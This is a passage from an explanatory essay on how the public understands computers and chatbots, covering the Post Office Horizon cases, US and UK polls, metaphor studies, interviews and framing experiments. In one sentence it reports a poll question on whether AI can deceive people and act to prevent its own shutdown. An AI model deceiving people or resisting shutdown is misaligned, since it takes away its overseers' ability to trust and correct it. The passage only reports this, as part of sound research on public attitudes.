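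The saying is literally true of every machine described so far. The Zune that froze on the last day of 2008 was following its code exactly, and so is a chatbot when it multiplies its weights and draws the next word. The saying misleads when people take "what we told it" to mean "what we meant". Beginners soon learn the difference when they try to write a program.

### Hidden minds, cheating toys and buggy viruses

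Roy Pea, an American researcher on learning, described how beginners make that discovery in *Language-Independent Conceptual "Bugs" in Novice Programming* (1986). The "bugs" in the title are mistakes in the students' thinking. Suppose the first line of a program tells the computer to print HELLO if the size is 10, and the next lines count the size up from 1 to 10. The computer checks the first line only once, before the counting starts. But some students expected HELLO to appear when the count reached 10, as though the computer had kept the earlier request in mind.

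Other students believed a program could look ahead to its goal, or left out steps because they assumed the computer would fill in what they obviously wanted. Pea traced all these errors to one mistake, which he called the superbug. The students behaved as if a hidden mind in the machine could interpret their intentions. They were used to giving instructions to people, so they treated the computer like a helpful person.

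This is hard to fit with a simple account of the software view. The students typed the rules themselves, so they had better reason than anyone to know where the program's behaviour came from, yet they still credited it with understanding. Pea's evidence comes from how they wrote and read programs. If a pollster had asked them whether computers have minds, many might well have said no.

For *The Second Self* (1984), the MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle talked to some 400 people, about half of them children, about what they thought computers were. In one scene, a boy is furious with Merlin, an electronic toy that plays noughts and crosses, because he thinks it cheats. His friends argue about whether it can. One says that somebody taught Merlin to play but that it doesn't know whether it wins or loses. A six-year-old girl adds that "knowing is part of cheating".

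The children knew that a person had made the toy play as it did. They disagreed about whether the toy knew anything, and believing that it followed rules a person had written did not settle that question.

Turkle also watched children with Speak & Spell, a talking toy that taught spelling. In one of its modes, the off button did not work until the toy had gone through its list of words. Some children found this alarming and took out the batteries to stop it. An ordinary software fault had briefly undermined their belief that they could switch the toy off.

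For *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (2010), Rick Wash interviewed 33 people in the American Midwest and sorted their ideas about viruses and hackers into eight mental models. In one model, a virus was simply badly written software. People who believed this thought they could catch a virus only by choosing to download and run a bad program, so they were careful about downloads but saw little need for antivirus software. Others believed that criminals wrote viruses to steal information, which gave them reason to take more precautions.

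Wash's study comes closest of the older research to the claim about AI. His interviewees based their explanations of what they did on how they thought the danger worked, and those who saw an attack as a bug left the attacker out of their explanations. He interviewed 33 people, too few to show how common each belief was, and relied on their own accounts of their habits. Seeing attacks as bugs was also not entirely reassuring, because it made people wary of unfamiliar programs.

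### A fault that hundreds of courts missed

Kane assumes that people have learned how much harm bugs can do. The British Post Office case gives reason to doubt this, at least for people in authority.

From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system from the computer company Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of the branches, had to cover any shortfall between the cash in the till and the total on the screen. Some of these shortfalls were false and came from faults in Horizon. One fault, named after the Scottish village of Dalmellington, froze the screen while a user was confirming a delivery of cash. Each further press of the enter key recorded the delivery again, which created a false discrepancy of £24,000 at Dalmellington.

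The Post Office could bring its own prosecutions, and it charged subpostmasters with theft and fraud. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage* reports that convictions averaged six a year before Horizon and later rose by 766 per cent, which works out at about 52 a year. Flinders reports in *UK government risks 'perpetuating' Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* that Parliament passed a law in 2024 to overturn about 900 convictions. More than 100 people had already won individual appeals.

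A change in the rules of evidence made these cases easier to win. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer's output in court to show that the machine had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, consulted on dropping this requirement. The Post Office told it that the rule was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". Parliament repealed section 69, and judges returned to an older presumption. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) gives the classic wording, which is that "mechanical instruments", a term that includes computers, are presumed to have been "in order" unless there is evidence to the contrary.

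Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* describes the threshold for rebutting the presumption as low in principle, and once a defendant meets it, the prosecution has to prove that the system was reliable. But the evidence a defendant needs is usually inside the system. An engineer could have traced and repaired the faults that harmed the subpostmasters, but the subpostmasters had neither the code nor the records and could only point to the shortfalls. *Briefing presumption that computers are reliable*, written by a group of experts, describes the challenge as frequently insurmountable when a large institution runs the system.

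Thimbleby, a computer scientist, suggests in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* that people trust computers because computers do impressive things and so seem obviously reliable. Software companies promise much less. In July 2024 a fault in a product from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike had sold the product "as is", with no warranty of any kind.

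Horizon is imperfect evidence of what the public believed. The Law Commission recommended the presumption largely for practical reasons, and a judge can apply it without having any faith in computers. In 2009 the barrister Stephen Mason represented a bank customer trying to recover £2,100 withdrawn from his account through cash machines. Mason recalls in *Evidence from computers* that the judge accepted that one should be wary of taking the presumption at face value. Misconduct mattered too, and the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which no rule about computers would have prevented.

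People also learn from everyday life that software is less reliable than the legal rule assumes. In Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, a member of the House of Lords cites a colleague's remark that anyone who has agreed to update an app knows that programs have bugs and that companies fix them. This supports Kane. But a subpostmaster may have known that software has bugs and still been unable to convince a court that a particular program had a particular bug. Many people seem to accept that software has bugs in general, yet trust the program they are using.

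The presumption has remained in force since the scandal. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on whether it was still fit for purpose. The ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not what it considered material merely recorded by a device, such as text messages and breathalyser readings.

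In March 2026 peers proposed an amendment that would have abolished the presumption and required courts to satisfy themselves that disputed computer evidence was reliable. The debate is recorded in Hansard, Parliament's official record, as *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). One peer read out a letter in which the minister said that France, Germany and India already have stricter rules than England. The peers withdrew the amendment because they expected the minister to deal with the problem through new rules of criminal procedure. Lord Arbuthnot, who supported the amendment, said this left in place the "absurdity" of holding computer evidence to be reliable when people know it often is not.

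The Post Office is contesting appeals by convicted subpostmasters who used Capture, the accounting software that some branches had before Horizon. According to Hansard, Lord Beamish told the Lords that the Post Office seemed to be carrying on the argument that the computer cannot be wrong. Flinders's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* quotes a letter of May 2026 in which the Post Office's chairman gave a different reason. He wrote that it was unclear how far these convictions had relied on Capture, and that there seemed to be other evidence against the defendants.

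## Polls on how people think chatbots work

The Post Office prosecutions show what courts presumed about computers, but not how ordinary people think a program produces its output. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the research firm Tavern Research polled 2,301 US adults about AI, including two questions about how chatbots work. Searchlight's own analysis concentrated on attitudes, including those to danger and regulation. It also released the full dataset, and Punya Mishra, an education researcher at Arizona State University, analysed the answers to the two questions in *How do people think AI works?* (2026).

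| Question | Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| How did AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote down rules for writing | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What does AI do when someone asks it a question? | Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | Guesses which words come next, from learned patterns | 28% |
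| | Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| | Relies on a human in the background to write the answer | 6% |

The shares for the learning question add up to 95 per cent, and Mishra does not account for the rest.

### Rules, scripts and databases

Two of these answers, that programmers wrote down rules for writing and that the chatbot follows a script, express the written-rules belief. Neither was as popular as the database answer. Mishra does not report how many people chose both, so the share of adults who chose at least one could be anywhere from a third, if everyone who chose the script also chose the rules, to 54 per cent, if nobody chose both. AI safety writers who say the public thinks this way are therefore describing a common belief, but it may be a minority one.

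The database answer is a different mistake. People who picture a database think the chatbot's answer existed before they asked for it, but they need not think anyone wrote rules for how the chatbot behaves. This picture might still encourage the repair belief, since someone can correct a wrong entry in a database and it will stay corrected. That is a guess, because the pollsters did not ask about repair.

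People may also have chosen the database because it describes what they use chatbots for. In April 2026 YouGov showed American adults a list of tasks and asked which they had used AI for. Sixty per cent had used it to "look up the answer to a question", and the next most common task was getting complex topics clarified, at 40 per cent (*AI Usage poll results*, 2026). YouGov chose the wording, but "look up" is a natural way to describe typing in a question and getting a reply.

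The 23 per cent who thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions are harder to classify. Some may have imagined the chatbot playing those answers back, which is how a scripted program works. Others may have imagined it learning from them, which is partly right, because the later rounds of training use example questions with good answers.

When the pollsters asked what chatbots do, 86 per cent of respondents correctly said that they write and answer questions with text. Another 5 per cent thought they mainly play video games, 5 per cent that they control robots and 4 per cent that they manage spreadsheets.

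### Who gave which answer

On the learning question, graduates and frequent AI users were more likely to say that AI had read huge amounts of text. Older people were more likely to say that it followed rules written by programmers, and Generation Z, the youngest adults in the poll, were the most likely to answer correctly. Mishra gives the direction of these differences but not their size. The age pattern fits the idea that people apply what they learned from earlier computers to AI, but older people also use chatbots less, which alone might explain it.

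Regular chatbot users gave almost exactly the same responses as the whole sample when asked how chatbots produce answers. Of these users, 27 per cent said that the chatbot guesses the next words and 44 per cent said that it uses a database. A reply looks the same on the screen whether a program found it or composed it, so a person could use ChatGPT every day for years without seeing anything that contradicts the belief that it uses a database.

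The comparison is also less precise than it looks. A purely random sample of 2,301 people would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, but the published margin is 3.2, equivalent to a random sample of about 940. Weighting probably explains the difference, because counting some respondents more heavily than others reduces precision. About 30 per cent of the sample used chatbots at least sometimes. If those are Mishra's regular users, the margin on their 27 per cent is about 5 points, so they could be slightly better or slightly worse informed than everyone else.

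Mishra also reports that only 51 per cent knew that an AI "hallucinates" when it makes things up. 21 per cent thought the word meant that the AI was creating images in its mind, and 18 per cent thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. Non-users did slightly better than users (52 per cent to 49 per cent), but the gap is too small to mean much in a poll of this size.

Mishra's conclusion that half the public does not know that AI can make things up is too strong, because the question was about a piece of jargon. Someone can know that chatbots invent things without knowing the industry's name for it, and British evidence suggests that many people do know. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) found in its Public Engagement Survey that 74 per cent of adults were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate.

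Mishra's larger worry is that people who picture a chatbot as a database will trust it too much, because they think its answers are verified facts. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked 2,002 British adults how far they trusted different sources. On subjects such as health, elections and the law, between 63 and 70 per cent trusted chatbots at least somewhat to be accurate, but for most topics people trusted online search more. If people trusted chatbots because they pictured a database, one might expect them to trust chatbots and search engines about equally. But Enock and Margetts did not ask respondents how they thought chatbots worked, so the connection Mishra fears remains plausible but untested.

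### Guesses, missing options and web panels

On the question about how chatbots produce answers, only 28 per cent of people chose the correct option, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing among four options. If everyone either knew the answer or guessed at random, 4 per cent would have known it and another 24 per cent, a quarter of the remaining 96, would have guessed it. But people clearly did not guess at random, since more of them chose the database than the human in the background.

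The easy question about what chatbots do gives a rough estimate of how many respondents were clicking carelessly. Its three wrong answers drew 5, 5 and 4 per cent, the kind of even spread that random clicking produces. If everyone who chose them was clicking at random, other random clickers must have chosen the right answer by luck, and careless respondents would make up about 19 per cent of the sample. They would have added nearly 5 points to each option on the question about how chatbots answer. Subtracting those points leaves about 40 per cent for the database, 23 for guessing words, 16 for the script and 1 for the hidden human. Carelessness could therefore explain nearly all the votes for the hidden human and perhaps a quarter of those for the script, but not the popularity of the database.

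Attentive respondents pose a harder problem, because their answers may not reflect beliefs they held before the poll. The four shares on the question about how chatbots answer add up to 100 per cent, so they include no one who said they did not know. Someone who has never wondered how a chatbot works has to choose the answer that sounds most sensible, and the pollster counts that choice as a belief.

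The method of recruitment also matters, because a web panel can match the population in age and gender without being typical in how its members use computers. Enock and Margetts recruited respondents through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies, and matched them to the UK population by age, gender and region. Of these respondents, 92.7 per cent had used a chatbot, while a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC, which Enock and Margetts cite, put the figure at 58 per cent. For its survey, the department wrote to randomly chosen addresses and offered paper questionnaires, and it found that 59 per cent of respondents had used generative AI in the previous three months.

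The Searchlight sample shows no such excess of enthusiasts, since 42 per cent had never used a chatbot. But its members could still differ from the general public in ways that affect their answers, such as how much they read about technology.

### Feeling informed and being informed

The larger polls of 2026 have mostly measured awareness, use and confidence, which are easier to ask about than how chatbots work. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for the Pew Research Center report *What do Americans think AI is?* and found that 48 per cent had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26 per cent in 2022. Only 18 per cent of adults were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, but they made up more than a third of chatbot users. DC Journal reports that a 2025 Gallup poll of 3,128 Americans found that 98 per cent had seen or heard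 about AI in the past year and 8 per cent called themselves "very knowledgeable".

None of these figures shows whether people are right about how chatbots work. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competence with AI, combined three comparisons between people's ratings of their own knowledge and their scores on a test. The correlation was 0.055, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the margin of uncertainty included zero. All three comparisons came from one research programme, so the true figure for the public could be higher. Still, the result is a reason not to read Gallup's 8 per cent as the share of Americans who know how AI works.

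Using chatbots seems to raise people's confidence in their knowledge more reliably than it raises the knowledge itself. In an Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), chatbot users rated their own knowledge of language technology far higher than non-users rated theirs, by 0.93 standard deviations. The average user was still only neutral about whether they had a good knowledge of it. The American regular users did no better than everyone else on the answering question, but they might well have rated themselves higher too.

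Some polls about what AI can do indirectly show what people think it is. Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) reported UK polls by the research company Public First in *What does the public think about AI?* Only 31 per cent of adults were confident they could explain how modern AI models work. When asked about AI's strengths and weaknesses, many described a traditional computer that is good at maths and has a perfect memory, but is poor at common sense and at sounding sympathetic. Dupont and colleagues called this almost the opposite of the truth about the chatbots of 2024.

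These answers are some of the best evidence that people think of AI as working like older machines, because nobody prompted them with the words "rules" or "programmers". Even so, 47 per cent of people in the same research thought AI could reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s. Part of the 2024 verdict is also out of date. People who thought AI was good at maths because computers are good at maths now look less mistaken, although their reason was wrong. AlphaEvolve, a later system that uses a language model to guide a search for solutions, matched the best known answers to most of a set of 67 mathematical problems and improved on several.

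One American poll came close to testing whether people believe AI can always be switched off. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, asked people what AI systems could already do. Many knew that AI can recommend films and translate correctly. Just under half knew that it can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. This fits the idea that the public underrates how hard AI may be to stop. But a respondent who had never heard of a system resisting shutdown would also get the question wrong, even without firmly believing that people can always switch AI off.

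### Whether the right answers are right

The answer usually scored as correct in these polls is open to dispute. In *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, lists "LLMs are just next-token predictors" as a misconception. Mishra marked a very similar answer as correct.

Lin accepts that predicting the next token is an accurate description of the mechanism, but considers it a misconception to treat this as a complete description. A product such as ChatGPT can also search documents, query databases and use other programs. It runs some of the model's output as commands and adds the results to the text that the model works from next. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which gave a language model access to public genetics databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0 and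 0.44.

A respondent who has watched ChatGPT search the web and list its sources therefore has some reason to choose the database answer. That answer is still wrong about a model working alone, which stores no table of replies. It is also wrong about most searches because of the word "exact", since the model writes its own reply from what the search returns. But the pollsters asked what "AI" does, and Lin argues that the answer depends on whether "AI" means the model or the product.

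People who replace the software view with an accurate one may not worry more about AI risk, although AI safety writers assume they would. "It only guesses the next word" can be just as reassuring as "it only follows rules", and Lin warns that people who see the systems as mere parrots understate the risks from unreliability and misuse. Someone could answer all of Searchlight's questions correctly and still conclude that a machine that guesses words will never be capable of much.

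Lin's fifth misconception, that safety training is a filter a company can add to or remove from a neutral model, is closer to the repair belief than anything Searchlight asked about. Safety training actually changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Lin gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose political censorship is partly in its weights and partly in filters that the company runs in its app. Anyone can download the weights without the app's filters, but removing the rest of the censorship took further training or direct edits to the weights.

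Lin bases the argument on how the systems work and on other people's studies, and does not estimate how many people hold each misconception. Lin chose the six misconceptions, which come from scientists and publishers as well as the public.

Other tests have similar problems with their answer keys. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* includes a short 2025 quiz for people who have just read an explanation of how the models work. One question asks how a model generates text, and the accurate choice is that it repeatedly predicts "the next most likely word", rather than copying, using search engines or following strict rules. Another asks how the model picks each word, and the accurate choice is that it samples from several likely words instead of always taking the most probable one, so anyone who took the first answer literally would get this question wrong.

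A sample question in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) treats as false the statement that generative AI "has a deep understanding of the content it generates". The question does not specify the kind of understanding. According to Lin, models understand in the sense that they can use information appropriately across many tasks, but they have no human-like experience of what they write about.

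Even the answer "read huge amounts of text" is a figure of speech, since a training program does not read as a person does. Someone who imagines ChatGPT studying books as a pupil would could choose the same answer as an engineer, so the 39 per cent who chose it may include people who think of AI as more like a mind than a program.

### ChatGPT as something that feels

In 2024 the psychologist Clara Colombatto and the neuroscientist Steve Fleming published a study of whether people attribute consciousness to ChatGPT. According to the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024), two thirds of those surveyed thought that such tools have some degree of consciousness and can have experiences such as feelings and memories. TrendWatching reports that the sample was 300 people and that a third of them believed ChatGPT has no subjective experience.

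The two thirds include everyone who credited ChatGPT with any consciousness, however little, so the figure does not measure how many people think it feels things as they do. Respondents may also have meant something different by consciousness than researchers do. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that the researchers themselves said non-experts do not understand the concept as a neuroscientist or psychologist would.

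Answers probably depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, many Americans readily recognised that AI cannot experience genuine emotions. But a person who denies that ChatGPT has genuine emotions can still hesitate to rate it at zero on a scale. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) write in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* that people's beliefs about whether AI has experiences are distinct from their beliefs about its intelligence, such as its ability to reason and plan.

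In the 2024 study, people who used ChatGPT more often were more likely to attribute some consciousness to it. Using it may give that impression, or people who already see it as a companion may use it more. Some people also treat chatbots as company, whatever they believe about them. Enock and Margetts found that 31 per cent of those who used one at least weekly turned to it for personal and emotional support, and a quarter at least occasionally had meaningful conversations with it.

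The belief that ChatGPT has experiences competes with the software view, but one person can hold both, as the children's argument over Merlin suggested. If the figures from 2024 and 2025 both held for the whole public, the third who said that programmers wrote the rules could be the same third who denied that ChatGPT feels anything, or they could just as well all be among the two thirds who think it feels something.

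## How people describe AI in their own words

Someone describing AI in their own words can, in the same sentence, call it a program and say it has feelings. Researchers have collected such descriptions by asking thousands of people for one line each and by talking to about two dozen people at length.

### "AI is like ..."

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works, in the form "AI is like ... because ...". They recruited about 1,000 people a month through Prolific and collected 12 months of answers between May 2023 and August 2024. They told participants they cared about how people were thinking, not about accuracy. To keep out AI-written answers, they blocked pasting and removed 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's replies to the same question. They ended up with 11,790 valid metaphors.

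A program sorted these metaphors by meaning and put about 80 per cent of them into 50 groups. The researchers merged the groups into 20 and agreed on a name for each. The program then added leftover metaphors that were close enough to one of the groups, but about a tenth did not fit any group.

The two largest groups, "tool" and "brain", made up 10 per cent each and resemble the two views of computers that Lee found in 1963. Search engines made up 9 per cent, assistants and robots 8 per cent each, computers or software 7 per cent, and libraries 5 per cent. Smaller groups included teachers (3 per cent), friends (2 per cent), gods (1 per cent) and thieves (0.5 per cent).

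Tools, search engines, computers and libraries together account for about 32 per cent of the metaphors. That roughly measures how many people thought first of something familiar and inanimate, but not how many believe AI is ordinary software. None of the researchers' descriptions of the 20 groups mentions programmers or written rules. One person compared AI to a car engine because you get more out of it the more you put in, but someone could make that comparison without any belief about how AI is designed.

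The reason people give after "because" is often more informative than the metaphor. One person compared AI to a professor "because it always has the answer", a reason that would equally suit an encyclopaedia. In *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students*, which used the same kind of sentence, a pupil compared generative AI to a brain because it "collects data and makes it meaningful". Grouping the metaphors can also hide such details. The computer group includes someone who called AI "a computer actively thinking", so some of that 7 per cent may not see AI as a mere machine.

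Some of the metaphors that sound least like engineering describe training rather well. One person compared AI to a dog learning tricks, because it improves when you show it what to do and reward it for doing well. Companies similarly train AI by rewarding the outputs that people prefer. Another person said AI was like a child that absorbs things from the people around it. A poll that scored "animal" or "child" as a misconception would count people as mistaken when they had understood something important.

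A few people brought up danger without being asked. One compared AI to a tame wolf, and others mentioned the Terminator. About 2 per cent of the metaphors compared AI to plants and other living things, which the researchers describe as able to grow, "potentially beyond human control". But the question was about how AI works, so people who didn't mention danger may still worry about it.

### Scores for human-likeness and trust

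To measure how human each metaphor made AI sound, Cheng and colleagues used a language model that estimates how likely a word is to fill a gap in a sentence. For "AI is a teacher", the model compared "He is a teacher" and "She is a teacher" with "It is a teacher". If "he" or "she" was more likely than "it", the metaphor counted as human-like.

The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 per cent over the period. Metaphors comparing AI to a teacher, friend or assistant became more common, while comparisons to a computer declined steadily. The correlation between time and the monthly share of computer metaphors was −0.92, where −1 would be a perfectly even fall. This correlation measures how steady the decline was, not how large.

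Cheng and colleagues asked different people each month, so the trend does not show that anyone changed their mind. Part of the trend may come from changes in who answered. The share of white respondents fell from 74 per cent in May 2023 to 61 per cent in April 2024, and respondents of other ethnicities tended to give more human-like metaphors. The researchers call the sample nationally representative, but about two thirds of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, well above the share among American adults.

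Older respondents gave more human-like metaphors than younger ones and were more likely to call AI a friend, while younger respondents were more likely to choose a search engine. This is some evidence against the idea that older people simply apply what they learned from earlier computers. In the Searchlight poll, however, older people were more likely to say that programmers had written the rules. Many of them may believe that and still think of AI as a kind of companion, or the two results may come from different older people.

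After giving their metaphor, respondents rated their trust in AI by how far they agreed that it would be accurate, have a positive effect on most people, and be safe and secure to use. They also rated their willingness to adopt AI, including depending on its decisions and sharing their feelings with it. Demographic differences, frequency of use and the date accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphor groups raised this to about 15 per cent, and adding scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21 per cent. All these factors together accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in willingness to adopt AI.

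People whose metaphors for AI scored higher on warmth or competence trusted it more, and these two scores predicted trust about as well as frequent use did. Human-likeness was also associated with trust, but less strongly. "Brain" and "god" predicted higher trust, and "thief" predicted lower trust. When the researchers left out the three scores, "assistant", "friend", "teacher" and "library" also predicted higher trust. They did not single out "tool", "computer" or "search engine" as predictors of trust. Picturing AI as ordinary equipment may be reassuring, but these results don't link it to greater trust.

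People can have this kind of trust in AI and still worry about loss of control. Someone could trust ChatGPT with a recipe while fearing what later systems might do, and Cheng and colleagues did not ask about catastrophic risk. The warmth score also partly measures the attitude it is supposed to predict, since a person who calls AI "a wise old friend" has already expressed approval. The program that produced the scores sometimes scored descriptions wrongly, rating "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm.

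*The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026) describes a similar range of metaphors in journalism, academic writing and conversation, from the mechanical to the mythical. It argues that the choice of metaphor affects whether people fear AI unnecessarily or fail to guard against its risks. Cheng and colleagues' data cannot show whether this is true, because people who already like AI may choose friendly metaphors for that reason.

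### Magic, a searcher and a parrot

An interviewer can ask people what they mean. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed 19 people in July and August 2023, 18 of whom used ChatGPT and one Bing chat. Most used a chatbot at least once a week, and nine had a technical background. The study was about privacy, although the recruiting materials did not say so. During interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, participants drew diagrams of how the chatbot turned their question into an answer. The researchers identified three pictures:

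| Picture of ChatGPT | People who held it | Of these, with a technical background |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | 4 | 2 |
| A super searcher | 8 | 1 |
| A stochastic parrot | 6 | 6 |

They did not place the remaining participant in any group.

People in the magic group said little more than that a message goes in and an answer comes out. The group's name comes from one participant's phrase, "some kinds of magic I don't know". Its members were admitting that they didn't know what happens in between. One woman in the group used ChatGPT every day and had also tried Bard, Bing chat and Claude, but she called it a black box and said, "I never thought about that before." A poll like Searchlight's would still have recorded a belief for her.

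In the "super searcher" picture, a chatbot breaks a question into keywords, looks them up on the internet or in a database, and combines the results. People who held this picture often thought that written rules or human workers were also involved. One imagined rules that matched keywords to databases, and another assumed that people helped to produce the answers. Respondents to Searchlight's poll had to choose one of these explanations, so some who picked the database may also believe that the chatbot follows written rules. If so, belief in written rules is more common than the poll suggests.

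"Stochastic parrot" is a nickname for a system that strings words together according to probability. The six participants in the stochastic parrot group explained that a single trained model produces the answer word by word. All six had technical backgrounds, but so did two people in the magic group and one in the searcher group. Some of the 19 participants came from the researchers' social networks, so the counts don't show how common each view is among the wider public.

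The interviews also suggest that people's beliefs about how AI works can affect what they worry about. A language model sometimes memorises parts of its training data, so something that one user types could appear in an answer to another. Eight participants thought the company used their messages only to judge how good the answers were. One of them could not see how the zip code she had typed might affect later answers. The researchers concluded that her understanding of the system made this risk hard for her to imagine.

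Only three participants raised memorisation before the interviewers did. When the interviewers explained it to the other 16, however, only four became more concerned. Many of the rest said they had not shared anything sensitive. One of the three who already knew about memorisation had seen it happen when he typed a classmate's name into a programming assistant and it filled in the classmate's school ID number.

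*Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) reports a related result. Using an approach taken from Wash's study of home computer security, it found four mental models of where people's data goes when they use a chatbot. The model a participant held was related to how much they trusted the chatbot and the services around it. Both studies dealt with worries about personal data, and neither shows that people reason the same way about losing control of AI.

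### Machine and mind in one person

One man who thought people helped to produce his chatbot's answers had talked to it about his brother, who had died. "He asked me to talk to him about my brother," he told the interviewer, and "He wanted to know everything." The man may have called the chatbot "he" out of habit, or because he thought a person was involved.

That explanation does not fit another participant, who described ChatGPT as a trained model that predicts words but also talked to it for company. Nothing in the interviews suggests that he felt a contradiction. Zhang and colleagues list him among six participants, from all three groups, who treated it as a friend or therapist.

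For *8bit-GPT* (2025), researchers ran a chatbot on an obsolete Macintosh and asked people to talk to it. One participant, looking at the equipment, wondered, "Is it alive, is it not alive", and said that part of it looked like a brain, but insisted, "I'm not personifying them". Another was willing to use human terms because they were convenient, while remembering that the chatbot was "fundamentally just math". The instruction to talk to the chatbot and the eerie set-up both encouraged this kind of language. Counting human-sounding words would have given a false picture of the second participant's beliefs, because that person used them deliberately and did not take them literally.

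*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes the name "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a human-like mind in text that does not provide enough evidence of one. Pareidolia is the habit of seeing faces in clouds, which people can do even when they know that a cloud is water vapour. Similarly, knowing that a chatbot is a computer system may not stop people from responding to it as a mind.

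The word "machine" is also an unreliable guide to belief. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), participants explained why some of a chatbot's answers seemed machine-like. One complained that an answer did not credit other people, as a nicer person would have. Another found the answers too formal, like a textbook, and a third compared them to Wikipedia. These comments were about manners and prose style rather than rules or code. A poll respondent who calls AI "just a machine" could mean any of these.

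### An error or an act of will

In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) had 20 people talk to ChatGPT 3.5 until it produced meaningless replies, and then interviewed them. Participants who had studied computer science or regularly used language models called such a reply an error. Novices thought the model was acting on its own. ChatGPT had seemed soothing and polite, but after the meaningless replies it struck people as an obscure alien or as a human-like being that might be hostile to humankind.

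*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that experienced users went back to thinking of ChatGPT as a machine and carried on, while novices felt an uncanny unease and a general fear of AI.

This is some of the best interview evidence that thinking of a fault as a mere error keeps people calm, which is the inference AI safety writers attribute to the public. But it was the experienced participants who made this inference. The novices, who should have been most likely to mistake the fault for an ordinary bug, thought the model had a will of its own and were frightened. Participants may also have meant different things by "error", since a computer scientist can call a reply an error without believing that anyone could patch it. The result is suggestive at most, because the study had only 20 participants and the model is now several generations old.

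Few studies seem to ask people directly who made a chatbot behave as it does, whether anyone can repair it, or who could stop it. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a survey of 960 people in the United States. The survey described failures of an imaginary chatbot called Waso, most of them based on reported incidents. In one scenario, a user asks for a nut-free recipe and Waso suggests one that contains nuts. In another, Waso keeps describing a female doctor, however often the user asks for a male one.

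Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of failures that begin with developers' choices, such as collecting data improperly. So people may know that chatbots go wrong without connecting this to how companies build them. They could believe that the failures are simple bugs, but these findings do not show that they do.

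When Li and colleagues asked who should deal with the risks, many participants named users and the public as well as governments and companies. This seems inconsistent with the idea that people expect engineers to patch every fault. However, the researchers didn't ask who could fix them. A respondent who wants the government to step in may think that companies can't fix the problem, or that they could but won't.

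## Experiments that change how an AI system is described

Framing experiments randomly assign people to read different descriptions of AI, so they can show whether thinking of AI differently makes people more or less worried. Surveys and interviews record only what people already think.

### Ten names for a machine

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, changed nothing but the name. They recruited 397 people through Prolific, most of them British, and asked each about one of ten things, including "computer program", "robot", "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence". The questionnaire did not define the term or say what the thing was for. People rated how far they agreed with a series of statements, from 1 to 5, for example that artificial intelligence "is controllable by humans" or has intentions. The average ratings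 for six of the ten terms were:

| Term | Controllable | Human-like | Capable | Familiar | Easy to picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 4.22 | 1.65 | 4.23 | 4.34 | 4.19 |
| Robot | 3.93 | 1.90 | 3.85 | 2.54 | 3.46 |
| Computer program | 3.91 | 1.76 | 4.10 | 3.80 | 2.91 |
| Algorithm | 3.69 | 1.97 | 3.74 | 3.26 | 2.41 |
| Artificial intelligence | 3.52 | 2.39 | 4.01 | 2.98 | 2.89 |
| Machine learning | 3.38 | 2.09 | 3.69 | 2.79 | 2.15 |

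People rated a computer, a robot and a computer program as more controllable than artificial intelligence, and the differences were statistically significant. The choice of term accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in ratings, so people who had read the same term still disagreed a good deal. All ten terms scored above the midpoint of 3, meaning even machine learning seemed more controllable than not.

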